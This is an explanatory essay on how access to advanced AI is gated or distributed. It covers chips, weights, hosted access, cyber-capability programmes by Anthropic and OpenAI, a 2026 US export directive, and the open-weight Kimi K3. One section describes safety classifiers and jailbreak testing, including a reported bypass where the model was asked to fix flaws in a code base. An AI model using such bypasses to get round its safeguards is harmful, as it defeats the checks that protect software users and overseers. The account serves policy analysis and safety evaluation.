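# Concentrated and distributed access to advanced AI: how the two regimes work, compete and coexist

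## What does access to advanced AI consist of, and who can grant or withhold it?

Access to advanced AI is the ability to use, alter or build frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. An AI system has several layers, from the chips to the app on a phone, and different organisations may control different layers. Public debate usually reduces this to a choice between "open" and "closed" systems. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model.

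Access to any of these layers can be gated or distributed. Under a gated regime, also called concentrated access, people need permission from a company, a state or both to use or develop a capability. Under a distributed regime, the capability is available by default to anyone with the means to use it. The regime depends on whether people need permission, not on how many have access. A service with a billion users is still gated if the company running it can refuse them, while a model that anyone may take is distributed even if few people own the machines to run it.

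At each layer, it helps to know whether the holder can keep outsiders out (economists call this excludability) and whether it can later take access back.

### The layers, from chips to products

Developers train and run large models on specialised chips, with tens of thousands in the largest clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of hardware as a policy tool, explains why access to these chips is comparatively easy to restrict. A chip is a physical object with finite throughput, so one party's use of it displaces another's. Whoever possesses it can shut others out by disconnecting the network or the power, and can expel a hacker after noticing the intrusion. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated that market when the study appeared, and most major model developers were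 either their subsidiaries or their partners in computing deals. A developer that rents chips can lose access overnight, while one that buys them is much safer because the seller can't switch them off after handing them over. Export controls (legal requirements to obtain a licence before goods or technology go abroad) are therefore most effective before delivery.

A developer can control access to its training data, code and methods as long as it keeps them secret. Once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and removing the original from a website achieves little. Patents, contracts and criminal law limit their spread somewhat, but less so across borders; the same study cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Some know-how also resides in people, who can change employers. The study gives the shortage of computing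 in universities as one reason why many AI professors have moved to industry, which suggests that control over chips brings some control over expertise.

All that spending produces weights that fit in a file, and the developer controls that file until it publishes, leaks or loses it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its data and training code are public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models "come with no undo button". They doubt that developers can reliably enforce licences that forbid certain uses, and cite the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition.

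Giving the file only to approved people has not worked well either. Meta restricted the weights of its language model, LLaMA, to researchers and others it approved case by case, but the weights leaked within a week (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). Engineers have proposed ways to control distributed models, such as encrypted weights that need a secret key or software licences that expire. These might let a developer withdraw access to a copy on someone else's computer, but they are likely to be less secure than keeping the model on the developer's own servers.

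With hosted access, the alternative, the model stays on its provider's machines, and users send requests and receive answers. The provider can demand a login, watch for misuse, cap the number of requests, remove a capability found to be dangerous, or close an account. The developer of a closed model decides who may host it, whereas any firm with enough chips can host an open-weight model. A customer turned away by one host of an open-weight model can use the same weights through another host or run them on its own machines, so losing hosted access does far less harm than it would with a closed model.

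Most people use AI as a finished product. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) calls the software that surrounds a model and fits it to a task a "harness", and gives Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as an example. Product makers restrict access more finely than model hosts do, by subscription plan, country and feature. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's always-on personal agents, called dots, reached subscribers on the $20-a-month ChatGPT plan only in December 2026. Before then, OpenAI offered them on more expensive plans, but not in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. After the December expansion, the agents' payment service still worked only for subscribers in the United States.

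An independent firm that builds its product on another company's hosted model controls who can use the product, but needs that company's permission to use the model. In the early days of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, outside developers needed OpenAI's approval for their applications. OpenAI would probably have approved a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but it was keen to prevent open-ended chatbots.

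### From staged release to structured access

Developers began to think about release in this layered way after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. The company said it worried about fake news and impersonation, and published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (a parameter is roughly a single weight). It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion after nine months.

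*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of what it did while it withheld the full model. OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. It also monitored public forums, where it found some discussion of misuse but little evidence that the people involved could carry it out, though it admitted that it knew little about what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. Meanwhile, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated the model. One chose not to publish, but another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI's team concluded that secrecy would no longer work, since motivated people could reproduce the results from what OpenAI had already described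 and released.

The delay allowed nine months of study but gave OpenAI no lasting control. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why. A model is both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use without seeing inside it. A developer cannot reliably prevent misuse by withholding some of the information, because no level of disclosure permits only good uses. The paper's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive, so Microsoft researchers published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of the model.

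Shevlane's proposal, structured access, is to let people use a model without giving them the underlying information. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because its smaller versions were weaker at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing prevented people from modifying them. His early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its servers and rented out.

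Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options on a scale with six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can reach any part of the system;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access through a simple interface;
- cloud access through a programming interface, which lets outsiders build on the model and sometimes adjust it;
- downloadable, where the weights are available but some components, such as the training data, may not be;
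- fully open, with every component public.

The scale describes access more precisely than a binary choice between open and closed, but the binary view persisted after the scale was introduced, and Özcan and colleagues were still arguing against it in 2025. The scale is also inconsistent, because staged release is a timetable while the other five levels describe what outsiders can access. GPT-2, for example, started as "staged" and is now downloadable. Developers can also lose control of the timetable. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had planned to host it first and publish it later, but its weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

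Solaiman surveyed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed and limited access became more common for language models after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. She attributes this partly to caution about risk. Companies also had commercial reasons to restrict access, as Shevlane acknowledges in the case of GPT-3, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the restriction was for safety.

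### Open or closed, distributed or concentrated

The gradient records what a developer has released. How many people can benefit is a separate matter, and the two can come apart completely.

Consumer AI is widely used, but control over it is highly concentrated. OpenAI said at its developer conference that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's Russian news report *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). By December more than 100 million people were paying for it, Mediasat reported. Every user depends on servers that OpenAI controls, and the company can change the terms for all of them at once. Its largest rivals work in a similar way. Google counted a billion monthly users of its Gemini app in August, and Meta had claimed more than a billion for its assistant the previous autumn, though TVN24's *Globalny fenomen.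 Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* rightly warns against comparing monthly counts with OpenAI's weekly one.

Anyone may download a very large open-weight model, and nobody can take it back. But *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from access, which depends, among other things, on resources, technical usability and usefulness for the task. It estimates that running DeepSeek v3, a leading Chinese open-weight model of the time, on one's own premises would cost at least $256,000 in chips alone. A smaller model can run on a personal computer, and renting hardware is cheaper than buying it for occasional work. Still, a student with a laptop and a free ChatGPT account may have better practical access to a closed frontier model than to an open one.

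People disagree about how much open weights widen access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) claims that they spread the capacity to develop, govern and benefit from AI beyond a small set of incumbents. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) argues that computing resources, data and expertise create hierarchies within open ecosystems too, and cites earlier work in which closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure only what customers currently choose. A firm that pays for a closed model may still bargain harder, or leave sooner, because an open one exists.

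People who run open-weight models on their own computers don't need a cloud provider, but they still rely on a handful of firms to keep the models running on ordinary hardware. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined 7,681 accepted code changes to llama.cpp, a free program for running such models. Individual volunteers wrote about 65% of the changes in the project's first quarters but about 30% by 2026, as chip makers, other companies and the core team took over more of the work. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, the company whose website distributes most open-weight models. ChatGPT users are still more dependent, because they have no copy of the model or software to keep using if OpenAI cuts them off. The code of llama.cpp is open, so others could carry on from the last version if Hugging Face neglected it.

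### Using a model and being able to build one

Seger and colleagues noticed that companies were using the phrase "democratising AI" for four different aims: widening use, participation in development, the sharing of profits, and the say people have in how society governs the technology. These aims can conflict. If the public votes to restrict a dangerous system, governance becomes more democratic but fewer people can use the system. Sharing the benefits also doesn't always require wide use. If a drug-discovery model might help someone design a toxin, a few licensed laboratories could operate it and everybody could still have the medicines.

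The difference between using a finished model and developing one matters most for who can grant or withhold access. Developmental capacity is the ability to train or substantially modify an advanced model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that running a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips, compared with the tens of thousands in a supercomputer used for training. Serving millions of customers also takes enormous numbers of chips, which is one reason hosting favours large firms too. Published weights give their holder some developmental capacity, because retraining an existing model on new data costs far less than starting from nothing. But as Özcan and colleagues point out, nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data.

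Many people can help develop an AI model and still depend on a single grant of computing time. More than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, an open language model that works in 46 languages, in a year-long project that Hugging Face coordinated and the French government funded. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports that such collaborations ran on publicly granted supercomputers. Although many volunteers contributed their skills, the owner of the machine could have refused them time on it.

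He also separates open access, where no rule limits anyone, from a commons, where the people affected can take part in changing the rules. Downloading a model gives a person open access but no part in changing the rules. Shevlane similarly argues, in legal terms, that unrestricted access gives each user the freedom to do as they like with the technology but no power over what others do with it. Someone who wants a say in the rules has to get it from the gatekeeper at the relevant layer or from a government that can overrule the gatekeeper. The opportunities for both vary considerably between layers.

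| Layer | Usual gatekeeper | Can the gatekeeper exclude outsiders? | Can the gatekeeper withdraw access later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and rented computing | Chip owners and cloud companies; states, through export controls | Yes, because chips are physical and scarce | Yes for rented computing; rarely for chips already sold |
| Training data and know-how | The developer and its staff | Yes while they stay secret; hardly at all after publication | No, apart from legal action against particular users |
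| Weights | The developer, until release, leak or theft | Yes before release; selective sharing tends to leak | No |
| Hosted access | The provider that runs the model | Yes, by user, purpose or volume of requests | Yes, at once; users of an open-weight model can change hosts |
| Finished products | The product's maker, and behind it the model's host | Yes, by price, plan, country or feature | Yes, for products that run on the maker's servers |

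## How do companies and governments decide who may use a model?

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse customers or give them different versions of it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to ration their models' ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Finding such a flaw (a vulnerability) takes much the same work whether the person intends to fix it or break in through it. A filter that looks only at the request therefore often can't tell a defender from an attacker, so the companies started checking who was asking. From June the US government also had a say in who got access.

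### How Anthropic picked its first users

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who wouldn't handle them safely. Project Glasswing was its plan to let selected defenders use the model first.

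Anthropic chose the defenders itself. It named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Members could scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for this work. Once members had used the credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $125 per million received. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

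Anthropic's criteria for choosing organisations became clearer when it expanded the programme. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, including more suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, presumably because a thief could reach the model through a badly defended partner.

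If only a few organisations can have a tool, it makes sense to start with those whose failure would hurt the most people. But Anthropic made the estimates itself and gave only a rough figure, so organisations outside the programme could not check why they weren't included. Anthropic had also offered the tool to only about 200 organisations, although it said in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers were likely to need the most advanced cyber tools.

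### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to the Glasswing members. This arrangement is close to Shevlane's structured access, because Fable 5 is as capable as Mythos 5 until the conversation reaches a restricted subject.

The switch works through classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, they flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. When they flag something, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. It had set the classifiers to catch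 many harmless requests too, so that Fable would answer only requests that looked clearly safe.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Some attacks are spread over many requests that look innocent individually, and staff can only find them by looking back at earlier requests. The company promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee read it.

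Because the safeguards are separate from the model, Anthropic can lift them one subject at a time. It planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards from Fable 5 and leave the cyber ones on. A vaccine researcher would then get the help she needs without getting help with breaking into computers.

All of this depends on the classifiers working. In Anthropic's own cyber tests, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody in those tests was trying to get round them. Outsiders who did try, in more than 1,000 hours of a paid bug-hunting contest, found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first session. A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote in its Glasswing announcement that it had not yet built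 safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. The work may have been almost finished by then, but an official who read both announcements had some reason to ask what had changed in a week.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, a set of security products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* introduced two tiers of approved users in August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for more advanced work such as authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems.

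The company then applied the scheme to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The public gets Astra with standard safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that only a small group of "alpha testers" received Astra's full cyber capabilities at first. The group included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to watch how the model performed with them before widening access through Daybreak Blue.

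As of the end of November, OpenAI's help page still lists standard safeguards for Blue users of GPT-6 Astra, unless they work inside an organisation that also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has reduced refusals only with Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs another approval on top of Red. Blue is enough for less capable models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, and OpenAI warns buyers that no contract or purchase guarantees access to either.

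Even after an organisation is approved, the looser safeguards do not apply by default. An administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's programming app a user then turns them on for a request. Approved organisations may not resell the access or build it into anything their customers use.

### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic replaced its hand-picked list with an application system on 6 October and moved the Glasswing members into the top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules in detail.

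| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

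An application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant proves who it is. An individual shows a physical passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.
2. It describes its security work and, for the higher tiers, proves that it does that work. An established testing firm can show an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or redacted report from the past 12 months.
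3. It attests to its own security. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and access keys that change at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.
4. Once Anthropic approves the application, the organisation's administrator assigns the access to particular staff. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.
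5. Anthropic keeps the users' data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations have an exemption. Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, among them extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.
6. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An applicant it rejects can try again after seven days.

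This is much more open than the first Glasswing list. A firm that fails can usually work out which document it lacked, and it can use a lower tier while it waits for a higher one. Anthropic admits that demand is delaying its Red Team reviews. Established companies can produce the required proofs more easily than new companies can. Anthropic still makes the final judgement, and meeting the listed conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

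Unlike the other tiers, the top tier is one where Anthropic no longer decides alone who gets access. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries, and a foreign electricity company that wants to join them must now pass a review in which the US government takes part. This arrangement grew out of the events of June.

### The order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) begins with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Much of it concerns the defence of government computers and a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate how they find vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. Section 3 covers new models.

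Trump gave the agencies 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The process considers only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that was alarming only for its knowledge of biology.

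The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early. The agencies had to design all of this in consultation with the White House chief of staff.

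A developer that followed the whole sequence would show a model to the government up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and any public release would come after that. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the extra period.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The order contains no penalty for developers that don't take part, and it gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

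### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had launched three days earlier. The suspension covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country also counts as an export (a "deemed export"), so the directive could apply to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers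 and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to establish users' nationality.

The government was concerned that hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards, and its case is stronger than Anthropic presented it. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with classifiers in front, and Anthropic thought Mythos too dangerous to sell to the public. Anyone who got fully past the classifiers would have what the company called the strongest cyber capabilities of any model. Anthropic also conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Because the model was hosted, the government could stop all use of it during an investigation and restore it later, which it could not have done with a published model.

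Anthropic objected mainly to the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company wrote that the letter gave no specific account of the concern and that officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

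Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. The directive came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, though all three are less capable than Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

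If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any capability that the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the company wanted to make the model available again. They also don't show what else the classifiers might miss. An official would want to know that, because even a bypass that yields only harmless results shows that the classifiers can miss something. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately widened the margin so that small failures would expose only harmless behaviour. That is a good reply if the margin is as wide as the company believes.

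Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said this directive did not meet that standard. It added that applying the same test to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have narrow holes of this kind.

### How the models came back

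Mythos 5 returned first, and only for some of its users. On Friday 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it could release the model to "certain trusted partners". His letter changed nothing for Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), published by Bloomberg. Earlier in the month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing. The approved group included just over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

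The version with fewer safeguards became available again before the one with more because the government was approving named organisations. For a few days, it trusted a short list of recipients more than it trusted Fable's classifiers.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. If Anthropic reported this correctly, the center's view of the old safeguards is awkward for the government, because those safeguards had prompted the directive.

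On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model or share it with foreigners, according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls ended 18 days after the directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for the rest of Glasswing, including the foreign members.

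Anthropic made four commitments to the government in the same announcement. It would give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide teams and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic described these commitments as partly continuing nearly two years of joint testing, and said it had been working with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order.

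On the day of Lutnick's first letter, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to a preview group of customers whom the US government had approved, reportedly about 20. OpenAI said that the administration had requested this and that it expected to make the model more widely available in the coming weeks. Wingrove and Metz described this as a release limited under pressure.

### How voluntary was the voluntary scheme?

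On paper, an American developer needs nobody's permission to release a model. But section 3 of the order denies only that the section itself creates a licensing power, and a later section expressly preserves the powers officials hold under other laws. Export control is one of those powers. Lutnick's letter of 30 June announced that a licence was no longer required, which confirmed that one had been required until then. For 18 days the United States licensed access to two frontier models, though formally only access by foreigners.

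GPT-5.6 may be the better test of how the scheme worked, because Wingrove and Metz report only a request in that case. OpenAI was presumably free to refuse, but the government had shut down a competitor's best product just two weeks earlier. Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Those requests presumably came before the directive, since there was nothing left to withdraw afterward. A company that knew this history would have had good reason to treat the next request almost as an order.

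Working with the government before launch also did little to protect Anthropic. The company, the US government and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but Anthropic still received the directive three days after launch. Early access let officials examine the model but did not commit them to any decision about it.

On the other hand, the companies didn't need the government to make them restrict these capabilities. Anthropic had limited Mythos to a small selected group in April, eight weeks before the order, though it was already discussing the model with officials. The controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI now lists GPT-5.6 Sol as an ordinary model. So the scheme worked as a permission system for the strongest American models in late June, but then largely stopped working as one for the public versions.

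As of December, the US government helps decide who gets access mainly at the highest tier. SecurityWeek reported in August that Anthropic was widening access to Mythos "alongside US government partners", with a focus on critical infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version is available to vetted organisations through the company's verification programmes, and officials help review the highest tier. Companies again decide on general releases themselves. But the government still has its export-control power, and Bove cites the risk that it could turn Anthropic's models off again as one reason for the company to cooperate before it goes public.

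The framework should have settled some of this, but the government has not published the text. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* puts the framework's deadline at 1 August. The framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models, which would leave a large gap, since officials can't reverse those releases. One practical argument for the exemption is that choosing trusted partners makes little sense for a model that anyone will soon be able to download, but that is a weak argument against testing the model before release. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how far the exemption goes or what a developer has to do to qualify.

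It is reasonable to keep some details of the cyber benchmark secret. Publishing them could show attackers which abilities worry the NSA most, and could help a developer train a model that stays just under the threshold. These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. Anthropic publishes detailed conditions for its first two tiers without giving attackers much help, and the government could do the same for the recipients it approves.

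The order also offers no way to appeal. Its last section creates no new right for a developer to contest a designation, or for an organisation to contest being left off a list of partners. A developer might still challenge an export-control directive under other law, but the dispute over Fable 5 ended in negotiation and a letter, without a judgment on whether the evidence was good enough. The foreign members of Glasswing had even less recourse. When American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, the foreign members had no published criteria to meet and no official review to request, and could only wait for Anthropic to negotiate on their behalf.

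## What do published weights give their users, and what do they leave out?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use the model without the permissions a hosted one requires, but gets only part of what the developer used to make it.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only on its own platform. It published the weights on 27 July, moving the model from concentrated to distributed access. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent measures place it within one generation of the leading American models.

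### What a downloader can do

The most immediate gain is privacy. A hospital that runs K3 on its own machines can give it patient records without sending them to another company. Anthropic, by contrast, stores all traffic on its strongest models.

People who download a model also avoid the provider's filters. Moonshot compared K3 with closed rivals on 80 of its own programming tasks, some about cybersecurity. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, Claude Fable 5 passed 13 of the tasks to a weaker model and refused another, while 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals came from its cyber safeguards. Such filters are meant to hinder attackers but also hinder security engineers, and a downloaded model lets both groups avoid them.

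Researchers who download a model can read every weight, record what happens inside the model while it produces an answer, change part of it and run it again. Users of a hosted model normally see only its answers, and the provider may replace the model before anyone can repeat an experiment.

The holder can also adapt the model by training it on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free software for running K3 and training it further, available the day the weights came out. Customers of a hosted version may have fewer rights. For example, the cloud company Databricks forbids customers who use its hosted Kimi models to train competing models on the answers.

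Finally, the holder can keep the model. If Moonshot went bankrupt, changed its mind or received an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June, every existing copy of K3 would still work.

### What the download leaves out

A K3 user can't find out what Moonshot trained the model on. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the model lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". Withholding this information is common among open-weight models, and it is why many people object to calling them "open source".

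James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls publishing a model's weights without its training data "open distribution". In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he argues that withholding the data prevents whole lines of research. Outsiders cannot study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, or check how fairly that data represented different populations. The institute's standard for real openness is the top tier of a Linux Foundation framework, which requires developers to release the code, the tools and either the training data or a description of it detailed enough to audit.

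Outsiders who have the weights can test a model's behaviour about as thoroughly as they like, so Landay goes a little too far when he suggests that they need the data before they can test or challenge a model at all. But they can't trace a behaviour back to its cause, or be confident that they have found every behaviour. Nobody can read through 2.8 trillion weights and certify that no particular phrase will ever make the model do something strange.

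Published weights also don't come with the chips needed to run them. This matters for a large model like K3 but hardly matters for a small one. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, ran Chinese open-weight models with 30 billion and 106 billion parameters on his own laptop in 2025.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3's size gives a first estimate of the hardware needed to run it. A parameter stored at 4 bits takes half a byte, so K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. NVIDIA's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them have 1.41 terabytes, which is just enough for the weights but leaves almost nothing for the working memory the model needs while it answers.

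The real file is larger, at 1,560.94 gigabytes when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded and measured it. Moonshot published K3 in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, but according to SemiAnalysis it left several parts of the model uncompressed, including the part that processes images. Holding the file takes twelve H200s, and since these chips usually come in machines of eight, a buyer needs two machines, with sixteen chips in total.

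The software's developers recommend the same. vLLM is a popular free program for running models, and its *Kimi-K3* (2026) instructions spread K3 over sixteen H200s. One of NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* recipes specifies 32. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model "can barely fit" in a single machine with eight newer B300 chips. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 chips or more, which makes sense for a company serving many customers at once.

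K3 needs all this memory even though only about 104 billion of its parameters, under 4% of the total, take part in producing any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of it is divided into many small sub-networks, called "experts", and only 16 of its 896 experts work on each token. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts and they all have to be ready.

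Hyperstack also ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips, at a rental price of $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. Hyperstack is a vendor advertising its own machines, but the price is a useful guide.

Few users would save money that way. On the day of the release, Willison found seven hosts offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. At that price, $64 buys about 4.3 million tokens of answers, or nearly 1,200 a second for an hour. vLLM produced at most 370 a second for a single user, on newer chips than Hyperstack's. Sending long documents to the model would add to the hosted bill, but one person would still usually spend less by paying a host. An organisation that keeps the machines busy with many users might save money, and some users will pay extra for privacy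 or for a model that nobody can withdraw.

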